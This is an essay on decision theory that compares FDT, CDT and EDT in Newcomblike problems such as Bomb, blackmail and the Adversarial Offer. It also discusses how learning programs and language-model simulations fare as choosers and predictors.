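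*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends taking Left by arguing that you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one, an argument that a later section examines. A commenter on that post pointed out that FDT would apparently still recommend Left if the predictor had analysed your brain without simulating you. FDT's defenders therefore need an argument that doesn't depend on how the predictor made the prediction.

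### Judging the policy or judging the act

Abram Demski gave such an argument in his replies to MacAskill. He proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a procedure for putting people into it, and that we should judge people by how well they do under that procedure. Among the people the predictor in Bomb might examine, those who would take Left almost never see a bomb, and they save $100. Demski thinks that pointing to the one who does see a bomb is like criticising a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost.

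MacAskill objects to judging choices by your earlier expectations. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. If you judge by your earlier expectations, he argues, you will still order avocado. Demski answers that, by those expectations, the policy of ordering whichever you turn out to prefer was already better than always ordering avocado. Demski is right, which is why the dispute rarely comes up in ordinary life, where planning ahead and choosing on the day normally lead to the same choice. They can differ when someone has predicted how you would respond to what you see, and that prediction affects what you get.

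The commenter Vaniver said MacAskill's objection was like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. The comparison is unfair, because the passengers chose before they knew about the crash, whereas the chooser in Bomb can already see the bomb. Vaniver's other example is closer. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays you $2 if you win and costs you $1 if you lose. Nobody can force you to pay, but the predictor pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid after losing. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays after losing, so she never collects after winning and averages nothing, while someone who would pay averages 50 cents a bet.

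Paying the dollar seems right, but that may be because most of us were brought up to pay our debts, and we expect to bet again. MacAskill removed considerations like these from Bomb by making you the last person alive. Without these considerations, it is much less clear that someone who has lost the bet has a reason to pay.

Wolfgang Schwarz had made a similar objection a year before MacAskill, in criticisms he published after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In one of his examples, a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret unless you pay $1. You will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from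 premises the other would accept.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people in the same situation, those who pay the blackmailer do better than those who refuse, and those who take both boxes when they can see the million leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. FDT does better only if you also count its effect on which situations people get into. Schwarz thinks it is reasonable to count this, but he says the result still depends on the environment, since someone might set out to give followers of FDT bad options and followers of CDT good ones.

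Yudkowsky and Soares exclude that last case by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, where your payoff depends only on how you behave or would have behaved in the problem. In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because it ties the money to your judgement in a decision problem. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem would give the million to a follower of CDT if it foresaw that she would take one box, whatever her reason, while someone who punishes FDT's followers does so regardless of what they do.

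Schwarz's Procreation example is harder to dismiss. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. Among men who are alive, those who follow CDT have much better lives. FDT looks better only if you also count the men who would never have been born.

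Schwarz suggests another way to get some of FDT's advantages. If you are proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, CDT tells you to refuse, and a blackmailer who can foresee this will leave you alone. This changes what you want rather than how you choose. It doesn't help with transparent boxes, where he says such a person would still take both, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

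He also makes a technical objection, which is that FDT requires reasoning about what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. That is mathematically impossible, like 7 being even, and in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to reason about such cases. The objection is serious for FDT as a complete theory, but it doesn't affect the case for judging policies in advance, because the table of policies uses only the predictor's accuracy for each kind of person.

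Bentham's Bulldog gives an example that avoids Bomb's astronomical numbers. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he expects you to painfully cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Thirty years after waking, you still have both legs. If being awake is worth more to you than a leg, FDT tells you to cut one off. Bentham's Bulldog objects that you are already awake with 100% probability.

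The leg example is a stronger challenge than Bomb because almost every follower of FDT wakes up and has to give up the leg. Hardly any would see the bomb, which is why Demski could compare the chooser in Bomb to an unlucky gambler. A defender must say that giving up the leg is what it takes to get thirty years awake, just as paying $1,000 is what it takes to get a ride out of the desert. That reply is consistent, but it makes FDT's answer in the hitchhiker case look less obviously right.

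Armstrong compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he predicts will pay. A company that never pays will almost never be attacked. If the extortionist wrongly predicts that it will pay, it still refuses and loses its data, which Armstrong sees as the downside of a policy that works well in every other case. He thinks the critics are judging what happens in the one bad case while the defenders are judging the policy, and he doubts that the word "rational" can settle which of them is correct.

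He also dislikes examples in which one outcome is vastly worse than the other, because fear tempts people to play safe. A commenter on MacAskill's post made a similar point, noting that most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If we do that and make the predictor right 99% of the time, the Left policy costs $10 on average and the Right policy costs about $99. But if you can see the fine in Left, you must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. The two sides still disagree, so fear of the bomb can't fully explain their disagreement.

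*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes a compromise in which critics keep the word "rational" for the act that is best once you see the bomb, and FDT is treated as a theory of what it would have been good to commit to in advance. You could make one general commitment now, covering every case in which a commitment would have helped. The post imagines someone who has done this and then meets Bomb*. She weeps and reaches for the safe box, but finds she can't betray her earlier self and takes Left.

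MacAskill also separates the two questions. He proposes assessing people and acts each by their own effects, so it can be right to be someone who cooperates and still be right, on a particular occasion, not to cooperate. Bentham's Bulldog similarly distinguishes a useful disposition from a rational act.

This distinction seems correct, and it strengthens the critics' case about what to do when you can see the bomb. The policy table gives you an excellent reason to commit to taking Left before the predictor examines you. If you did so and can't go back, you have nothing to decide. If you can go back, or never committed, taking Left can't give you the benefit of the commitment, because you already know you are in the one case where it fails.

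### A note that may be wrong

The boxes in MacAskill's example are open, so the predictor's note only repeats what you can see. One commenter recommended ignoring the note and taking Left, arguing that you can't ask a dead predictor what she meant. This advice would be more reasonable if the boxes were closed and the note were your only evidence of what was in them.

Suppose the boxes are closed and everyone gets a note stating the predictor's forecast. For people who take Left, her forecast is correct with probability R. The note misstates her forecast with probability e, perhaps because she sometimes picks up the wrong card. This probability doesn't depend on what she forecast or what you do. Your note reads "Right". If you take Left, how likely is it that she was wrong about you and there is a bomb in the box?

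There are two ways in which someone who takes Left could have received this note:

- The predictor wrongly forecast Right, and the note is accurate. The probability is (1 − R)(1 − e).
- The predictor correctly forecast Left, and the note is mistaken. The probability is Re.

The probability that the predictor erred, given that you take Left and the note reads "Right", is the first of these divided by their sum:

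(1 − R)(1 − e) / [(1 − R)(1 − e) + Re].

With R = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this is one half. Of 10,000 people who take Left, the predictor wrongly forecast Right for 100, and 99 of them got an accurate note reading "Right". She correctly forecast Left for the other 9,900, but 99 of them got a mistaken note reading "Right". So 198 people took Left after reading "Right", and half of them found a bomb.

In general, if you take Left after reading "Right", either the predictor or the note must be wrong, and it is more likely to be the one with the higher error rate.

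| Predictor's error rate | Note's error rate | Chance of a bomb if you take Left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 8% |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in a million trillion |

The last row uses Bomb's error rate. If you take Left, the note is almost certainly false, even though only one note in a million is false.

EDT uses this figure because it conditions on both the note's contents and your taking Left. If burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion, EDT recommends Left when the chance of a bomb is below one in ten million. So it recommends Left in the last row, as FDT does, and paying $100 in the other rows.

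CDT doesn't use the figure, because it evaluates both options with the same credence in a bomb. If a follower of CDT thought the two forecasts equally likely before she read the note, that credence is now 1 − e, or 99.9999% when one note in a million is wrong. She pays the $100. (If she was already practically certain that she would take Left, she would also have been practically certain that the predictor had foreseen it. Her credence in a bomb would then be close to EDT's figure, and CDT would recommend Left too.)

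In Newcomb's problem, even slight doubt about a note can make the predictor's record affect what EDT recommends. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and you read in a note that it predicted you would take two boxes. If the note can't be wrong, the opaque box is empty and EDT recommends taking both. If one note in a hundred is wrong, the expected value under EDT is $500,000 for one-boxing and about $1,100 for two-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing if the note's error rate exceeds about one in 100,000.

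All these calculations need the predictor's accuracy for people who read the prediction before choosing, since announcing a prediction can make it false. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* showed that this causes trouble for Bomb itself. If someone takes Left when the note reads "Right" and Right when it reads "Left", the predictor is wrong about her whenever she gets an honest note. For the predictor's error rate to be one in a trillion trillion even for people like her, they must almost never get honest notes. The commenter worked out that if notes are very rare but nearly always honest, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when the note reads "Right".

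If you know you are such a person, you can't use the formula with the predictor's general accuracy. You take Left only because the note reads "Right", so your act gives you no evidence beyond the note. If you thought both forecasts equally likely at the start, the chance of a bomb is again 1 − e, and you should believe the note.

Seeing the bomb is like having a note that can't be wrong, so e = 0. The formula then gives a bomb a probability of 1 for any R below 1, so no track record makes a bomb less likely once you are certain you see it. If R is exactly 1, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because nobody could then see a bomb and take Left.

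Real eyesight isn't perfect, though. Suppose that one time in a billion, you would see a bomb that wasn't there. If you took Left and were completely sure that the predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, then by the formula you would almost certainly be hallucinating. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* acknowledges that someone really in Bomb* should wonder whether she had gone crazy, and sets this aside only because the example stipulates what she believes.

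But nobody could be that sure of the predictor. If, as before, you allow one chance in a million that you have misunderstood how she works, her error rate is at least one in two million. If a note tells you about the bomb, and such notes are wrong one time in a million, the probability of a bomb if you take Left is at least a third. If you see the bomb yourself, and your eyes are wrong one time in a billion, the probability is at least 99.8%. In both cases, paying the $100 is the better choice even under EDT.

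## Exploiting a predictor that is usually wrong, and being exploited by one that is usually right

A predictor that is usually wrong can still be useful. Suppose one is right about only 30% of the people who take one box and only 30% of those who take both. When a forecast with two possible answers is wrong, the other answer is right, so anyone who reverses this predictor's forecasts will be right 70% of the time. A predictor is least informative at 50% accuracy, and one that was always wrong would be as useful as one that was always right.

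A bystander who could see the forecasts would find them easy to exploit. If she bet $1 against each one at even odds, she would win 70 bets in a hundred and lose 30, making 40 cents a bet on average. (She would learn less if there were more than two options. In rock-paper-scissors, a forecast that is always wrong rules out one move and leaves two.)

A chooser can exploit the predictor without seeing its forecast. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,000, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $701,000. The predictor wrongly expects most two-boxers to take one box, so most of them find the million. EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does whatever the predictor's accuracy.

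The three theories also agree on taking both boxes when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor forecasts what people would do on seeing the million, and is again right 30% of the time. Of the people who would take both boxes, 70% find the million and leave with $1,001,000, and the rest leave with $1,000, for an average of $701,000. People who would take one box if it was full and both if it was empty average $300,700. So even a follower of FDT, who compares policies by their average payoff, takes both.

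An overall score of 30% does not establish any of this. If 70% of people take both boxes, a lazy predictor that forecasts one box for everybody is right 30% of the time, and reversing its forecasts only produces another lazy predictor. As before, the sum of the accuracies for the two acts shows whether a predictor is informative. The sum is 100% for a lazy predictor and 60% for the one that is right for 30% of each group. A sum below 100% is as informative as one the same distance above it.

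### When reading the forecasts backwards fails

A predictor needs information to do reliably worse than chance. One that is right about only 30% of the people in each group must have detected a real pattern and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This is unusual enough that a chooser should first suspect bad luck. A predictor that tosses a coin will get three or fewer right out of ten about 17% of the time. If you pick the worst of twenty such predictors, there is a 98% chance that it did that badly, and betting against it would be no better than betting against a coin. A score of 30 out of 100 is much stronger evidence that a predictor is reliably wrong, since a coin would do that badly only about once in 25,000 tries.

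Even if the errors are real, they may not apply to you. Suppose the predictor works from a questionnaire, and a printer swapped two answers on the English version, which 80% of people fill in. The predictor is correct for 15% of those people and for 90% of the people who fill in the French version, whichever act they choose. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.30. If you filled in the French version and knew only the overall figure, you would expect $701,000 from taking both boxes. With the 90% figure for your group, EDT values both boxes at $101,000 and one box at $900,000.

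Reversing also fails if the errors come from contrarians who hear the forecast, since they would defy the reversed forecast too.

Whoever runs the predictor can also track its accuracy, and could easily raise it from 30% to 70% by reversing every forecast. People who kept taking both boxes would then average $301,000 instead of $701,000, and EDT would favour taking one. The old record would mislead anyone who didn't know about the change. Pooling 500 forecasts from before the change with 500 from after it could also mislead, because the combined accuracy would be 50% even though the predictor was informative throughout.

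### A guessing game

In Newcomb's problem, the contest can end once the predictor is right about 70% of people, because followers of EDT then take one box and neither they nor the predictor has any reason to change. The contest continues in problems where you gain whenever the predictor is wrong and it gains whenever it is right.

In repeated play, a player and a predictor can each exploit any pattern the other settles into. Suppose the player presses one of two keys each round, winning $1 if the predictor guesses wrong and losing $1 if it guesses right. If the predictor is wrong on 70% of presses, the player wins an average of 40 cents a press until the predictor reverses its guesses. The player then starts losing and changes habits, and the predictor has to learn the new ones.

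The defence is to choose at random. Suppose you press "f" with probability q, independently of everything you did before. A predictor does best by forecasting the more likely key every time, so its accuracy is at most the larger of q and 1 − q. This maximum is lowest when q is one half, where every predictor is right half the time. You then break even on average against any predictor, even one that had usually been wrong.

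People are bad at choosing randomly in their heads. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, describes a simple program he wrote for a class at Berkeley, which guessed whether a person would next type "f" or "d". It was right between 70% and 80% of the time, mainly because people trying to type randomly switch keys too often. Aaronson couldn't beat it even though he knew exactly how it worked. Against one student, who said he "just used his free will", it was right exactly 50% of the time.

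A program of this kind can count which key has usually followed each short run of recent keys and forecast the more common one. *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) also found that when people try to produce random sequences, the patterns they leave are mostly short-range and allow forecasts with accuracy well above 50%. Someone with a second copy of the program could run it, see the next forecast and press the other key. Aaronson accepts that a chooser with a copy of the predictor's computer could defeat the predictor in Newcomb's problem too, but points out that the chooser doesn't have one.

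A random choice protects you only if the predictor can't foresee the result. Neal suggests deciding by whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, which you probably don't know until you work it out. The result is effectively random to you, but a predictor that has your phone number can work it out in advance.

Randomising doesn't help in Newcomb's problem itself if the predictor can respond to it. Aaronson supposes that you take one box with probability p, and that the predictor, knowing p, fills the box with the same probability. Your average winnings are then

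$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p),

which is highest when p is 1. A coin toss averages $500,500, compared with $1,000,000 for always taking one box. Neal adds that EDT still recommends p = 1 under this rule and CDT still recommends p = 0, although the predictor may be right only half the time.

### The Adversarial Offer

A predictor that is usually right can also exploit people, and followers of CDT may be especially vulnerable. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or none. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and for now he has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

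| Seller's prediction | Buyer's credence in it | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | p₁ | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | p₂ | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | p₀ | $3 | $3 |

If the buyer follows CDT, he treats the contents as settled and asks how likely each box is to hold money. The probability is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of one half or more of holding $3. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 after paying for it.

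But given the seller's record, whichever box he buys is empty with probability 0.75, because she predicted that he would buy it. It holds $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average, and he loses an average of $0.25. If 100 such buyers pay $1 each, about 75 of them get an empty box, and the seller pays out about $75 and keeps about $25. A follower of EDT conditions on buying, expects a loss and buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that other theories that recommend one-boxing, including FDT, would also recommend buying nothing.

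The buyer is right about how accurate the seller is. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with her that his box is probably empty. His mistake, if it is one, is to ignore her accuracy when he compares his options and consider it only after he has chosen.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. A buyer who follows CDT will buy if each filled box holds more than $2. A seller who is right 55% of the time profits on average if she puts less than about $2.22 in each filled box. With $2.10 in a box, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses about 5.5 cents on average. A seller who could predict purchases with 70% accuracy, as Aaronson's program predicted key presses, could use the original $3 and make an average of 10 cents a sale.

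The case is hard to dismiss as science fiction, because a program has already predicted the moves of people trying to be unpredictable better than chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020. It had won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws.

In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing it only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the boxes go on sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He could refuse to pay on Monday and refuse to buy on Tuesday, and lose nothing. But on Monday he predicts his own Tuesday choice as he would predict anyone else's, so he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. If he follows CDT, he therefore pays the $0.20.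 Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Followers of CDT can reply that their theory already gives different advice before and after the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines you, and that EDT does the same before and after you look into transparent boxes. The advice changes in the first case because you lose your influence over the prediction, and in the second because you learn what is in the boxes. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer just stops predicting whether he will buy and starts deciding.

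### Replies from randomising and ratifiability

The obvious reply is that the buyer should toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller expected him to buy one of the boxes, she put $3 in the other, so a random pick finds the money half the time and he gains $0.50 on average. He gains more if she expected him to buy nothing.

But CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss the coin, because the expected value of a random pick is the average of the two boxes' values, and an average can't be higher than both. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* works through this for Arif Ahmed's variant of the problem with Death and the two cities, here Aleppo and Damascus. For a small fee, a merchant will let you decide by a coin toss that Death can't foresee. Survival is worth 10. If x is your credence that Death is in Aleppo, then under CDT going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x), staying in Damascus is worth 10x, and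 tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. The first two values average 5, so at least one city is always worth more than the coin toss.

Ahmed considers this a decisive counterexample to CDT, because tossing the coin halves your chance of meeting Death. Lu defends CDT by arguing that we need to explain Death's extraordinary accuracy before we can trust our intuition about the coin, and that trying to explain it makes the intuition much less secure. This reply is somewhat persuasive when Death is nearly infallible, but it does little to defend CDT in the buyer's case, because it is easy to explain how a seller might be right 55% of the time.

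A follower of CDT may still toss a coin when two options are exactly tied, and a buyer who keeps track of his own leanings may well reach a tie. As he leans towards box 1, he becomes more confident that the seller predicted that choice, so box 2 looks better, and he may end up equally inclined to buy either. He still buys one, because he still expects to gain at least $0.50. If he tosses a coin to choose, he makes money, but if he always picks the box on the left, which CDT also permits, he loses it.

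The seller can also punish randomising. Suppose she fills neither box if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. That alone might protect him, because he won't buy if he suspects that both boxes are empty. But if she can watch him and remove the money when she sees him toss a coin, tossing it causes him to lose the $3. CDT then tells him to buy a box without tossing a coin.

Some followers of CDT also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best once you know you have made it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because you would still want the extra $1,000 after learning that you were going to take them. In the Adversarial Offer without a coin, none of the three options is ratifiable, so the requirement doesn't help the buyer choose. If he knows he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and the reverse is true if he knows he will buy box 2.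 If he knows he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one.

If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, buying each box with probability one half is ratifiable, and he makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she foresees a coin toss, randomising isn't ratifiable either, since he would rather keep his dollar. He would need to hide even the fact that he was randomising. Ratifiability is a reasonable defence for people who can make themselves unpredictable, but it can't help a computer program whose code the seller has read. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a decision theory that works for such agents too.

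They also consider a version of CDT that compares whole policies, as FDT does. This version avoids the certain loss because, on Monday, "buy nothing on either day" is better than "pay $0.20 to cancel". An agent who follows it still buys a box if there is no Monday decision before the offer. Oddly, an earlier trivial decision can also change what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you choose whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, a predictor examines you on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. You should take one box, because a policy that starts on Thursday can influence the prediction, but you should take both if there was no peppermint decision.

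Another modification, which seems more promising, is for the buyer to judge each box by the least favourable set of credences he finds reasonable, rather than settle on a single set. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every set. The drawback is that he will also turn down some good bets. But he is no longer misled by the fact that at least one of the seller's boxes must be full. That fact is useful only if he knows which box is full, or if the seller lets him buy both.

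### Losing to the same predictor forever

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, whose comparison of Bomb to ransomware appears in the last section, argued that a buyer who follows CDT would never learn from a long series of empty boxes. In his example, you play against Omega, which is perfect or nearly perfect at predicting you. You can say "zero", say "one" or leave. If Omega predicted the number you say, you lose 1 point and play again. If it didn't, you gain 3 points and the game ends. You lose no points by leaving.

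Whatever your credences about Omega's forecast, at least one of the numbers has a probability of one half or more of not being the one it forecast. A follower of CDT says that number and expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point. Omega foresaw this, so she loses a point. She repeats the calculation each round, so even after a thousand defeats she expects to gain at least a point from the next one. Armstrong adds that she could easily learn that Omega predicts other people perfectly.

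Omega doesn't have to be perfect for her to lose points this way. If it is right with probability a, she loses a/(1 − a) points on average before she wins the 3. She breaks even when a is 75%. At 70% she gains about two-thirds of a point on average, and at 80% she loses a point, so the accuracy of Aaronson's program would be close to the break-even point.

Armstrong's claim that the CDT agent can't learn seems too strong. After a thousand defeats, she can count her losses and conclude that Omega is right about her 99% of the time, just as the buyer in the Adversarial Offer knew that the seller was right 75% of the time. But CDT uses the same credence about Omega's forecast for "zero" as for "one", so Omega's tendency to match whichever she says doesn't affect how it compares them.

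Her defenders can also point out that if someone asks her today whether she wants to play tomorrow, she will expect to lose and decline. But Armstrong's game doesn't give her that earlier choice. Leaving is one of her options alongside the two numbers, and each time she chooses, one of the numbers looks better to her than leaving. If someone sold her the earlier choice for a small fee, she would be back in the position of the buyer on Monday.

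She would gain overall by flipping a coin, since she would lose one point on average before winning three. But CDT again gives her no reason to prefer flipping.

In *ACDT*, Armstrong modifies CDT so that the predictor's track record can affect which act it recommends. His method uses causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one event to another means that the first influences the second. When a follower of CDT evaluates an act, she removes all the arrows into her decision, including any from character traits that a predictor might have detected. This removes the connection between her act and the forecast. A follower of ACDT also removes those arrows, but then considers adding arrows from her decision to anything else in the graph, even past events. She keeps the graph that best fits her experience and chooses as CDT would recommend if that graph were correct.

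In Newcomb's problem, she might take one box a few times and both boxes a few times, and notice that the money matches her choice. A graph with an arrow from her decision to the forecast fits these results better than one without it, so she takes one box from then on. In the repeated game, she leaves after a few rounds. She doesn't have to believe that her act affects the past, because the arrow may just represent the predictor's knowledge of how she decides.

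*ACDT* uses a blackmail case to test whether she will draw a causal arrow wherever she finds a correlation, and so repeat the mistake of the son who avoided graduate school because it might be a sign of a fatal gene. She hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Under EDT she should pay, because among people who get the letter, those who pay don't have termites. But if she meets many such cases, including ones where no letter comes, she will find that her willingness to pay affects whether a letter arrives but not whether there are termites, and she will stop paying.

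The repair requires her to try both acts several times, which is impossible if she meets the predictor only once or if one of the acts kills her. Other people's results help only if she has already learned that they are a guide to her own. *ACDT* suggests that she could learn faster by starting with the belief that certain evidence, such as a predictor's long record, makes the extra arrow likely. This is sensible, but she then has to decide in advance how much a record should count, which is what her experience was supposed to teach her. A commenter also asked why she should doubt the causal structure of the world when she could instead doubt her decision theory and try several.

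### What learning programs do

Researchers have put simple learning programs in situations like these. Most use reinforcement learning, meaning they try out actions and gradually favour those that have earned the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic programs of this kind learned to take the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem.

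That is what you would expect if the predictor is right about each act with a fixed probability. A program that averages its rewards for each act estimates the figures that EDT uses. In the Adversarial Offer, such a program would find that it lost $0.25 on average when it bought either box, and would stop buying.

The result changes if the predictor forecasts how often the program takes each action instead of which action it will take this time. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues think this kind of predictor is more realistic for AI, because someone who knows a program's code may know its probabilities without knowing each random draw (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, 2021). In their version of Newcomb's problem, the program takes only the opaque box with probability p, and that box holds 10 with the same probability. The other box always holds 5. Taking one box therefore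 pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5.

Whatever p is, the program finds that taking both has yielded 5 more, so it takes both more often. This lowers p, and the opaque box is full less often. The program's average reward is 5 + 5p, so it falls from as much as 10 to 5, even though every comparison the program makes is accurate. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a program of this type explores enough and converges, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, even if that policy is the worst one available.

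In other problems, the ratifiable policy is also the best. In one version of Death in Damascus, meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0, meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5, and avoiding him is worth 10. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, for an average of about 6.7. Programs that reduced their randomisation slowly enough reliably found this policy. Programs that nearly always take the action that currently looks best can't settle on a mixture like this.

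Some programs may never settle on a strategy. Bell and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the program, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Programs that mostly chose the best-looking move switched from one favourite to another, and each favourite lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues suspect this would continue forever, but haven't proved it. Someone who saw only a short stretch of such a record would think the program had a stable habit, and would be wrong about its later moves.

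Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that respond to what a program would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that a program can do well across many such environments only if it takes its own behaviour into account. The program that slid from 10 to 5 did not do this.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that compares whole policies. Where an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for assigning a probability, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst of them, much like the modified buyer who refused both boxes.

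In this version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1 and the other holds either $10 or nothing, so EDT recommends taking one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The program took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. At 90% accuracy, taking one box earns $9 a round on average, compared with $2 for taking both.

This is the right answer, but the program didn't learn it from a track record. Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the predictor responds to the program's policy, and they say there was nothing left to learn. The experiment shows that a program can make the right calculation once it knows how the predictor works, which is easier than learning how the predictor works from its record.

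Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a predictor that might reverse its rule. The program chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism can change these probabilities before every pull. The program always picks the second arm, because that arm's probability of paying out is never below 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has a long record of paying better. Ignoring that record is reasonable against an opponent that could be making the first arm look attractive in order to exploit anyone who switches.

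Such caution lowers the score when nobody is hostile. In some simulated worlds of a third experiment, the arm that gave rewards more often also carried a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of the worlds had this trap, an ordinary Bayesian program with a prior of only 1% for the trap had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian program and a Bayesian program with the correct prior. When only 1% of the worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian program fell short of the best possible score by a median of 39.6 points, and the Bayesian program with the correct prior by 0.4.

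## Weighing a prediction made by simulating you

Aaronson's key-guessing program only counted how often each key had come next. A more advanced predictor could build a working model of how you think, show the model two boxes, and fill the real ones according to what the model does.

A record earned by simulation can apply even to unusual people. If Cassandra had simulated each contestant, the former intelligence officer would have had no reason to set aside the 99% record, because the simulation would have included her unusual career along with everything else about her. Private thoughts would be no reason to set it aside either, since a good simulation of you would come up with the same clever arguments you do.

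The record can still mislead you if you are hard to simulate. Neal points out that a choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. A simulator could be right about 99% of people and still do badly with those who waver until the last moment. How settled your choice is matters more than how much you resemble other people.

### How well existing simulations predict individuals

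Nobody can yet simulate a brain in that much detail, but researchers have asked language models to imitate particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 American adults and used an automated interviewer to question each of them for about two hours. In the revised version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to other survey questions. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

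| Basis of the prediction | Share of survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only demographic facts, the model was little better than a predictor that uses no personal information. In a sample of 200 people, its answers matched the person's own 61% of the time, but matched those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. With the interviews and surveys, its answers matched the person's own more often (73%) than the simulation's (64%).

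The extra information didn't help in five economic games played for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma, the closest of these tasks to Newcomb's problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the richest simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices on a retest differed from their first choices by 0.21. A simulator that gets 73% of survey answers right may therefore be much less useful for predicting what someone will choose in Newcomb's problem.

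Other studies have found a similar gap between predicting people in general and predicting individuals. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,058 people using their answers to hundreds of questions. On a score that gives credit for near misses, the simulations reached 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for the people's own answers when they were asked again. But in one choice between gambles, every simulation took the safer option, while the real people were divided.

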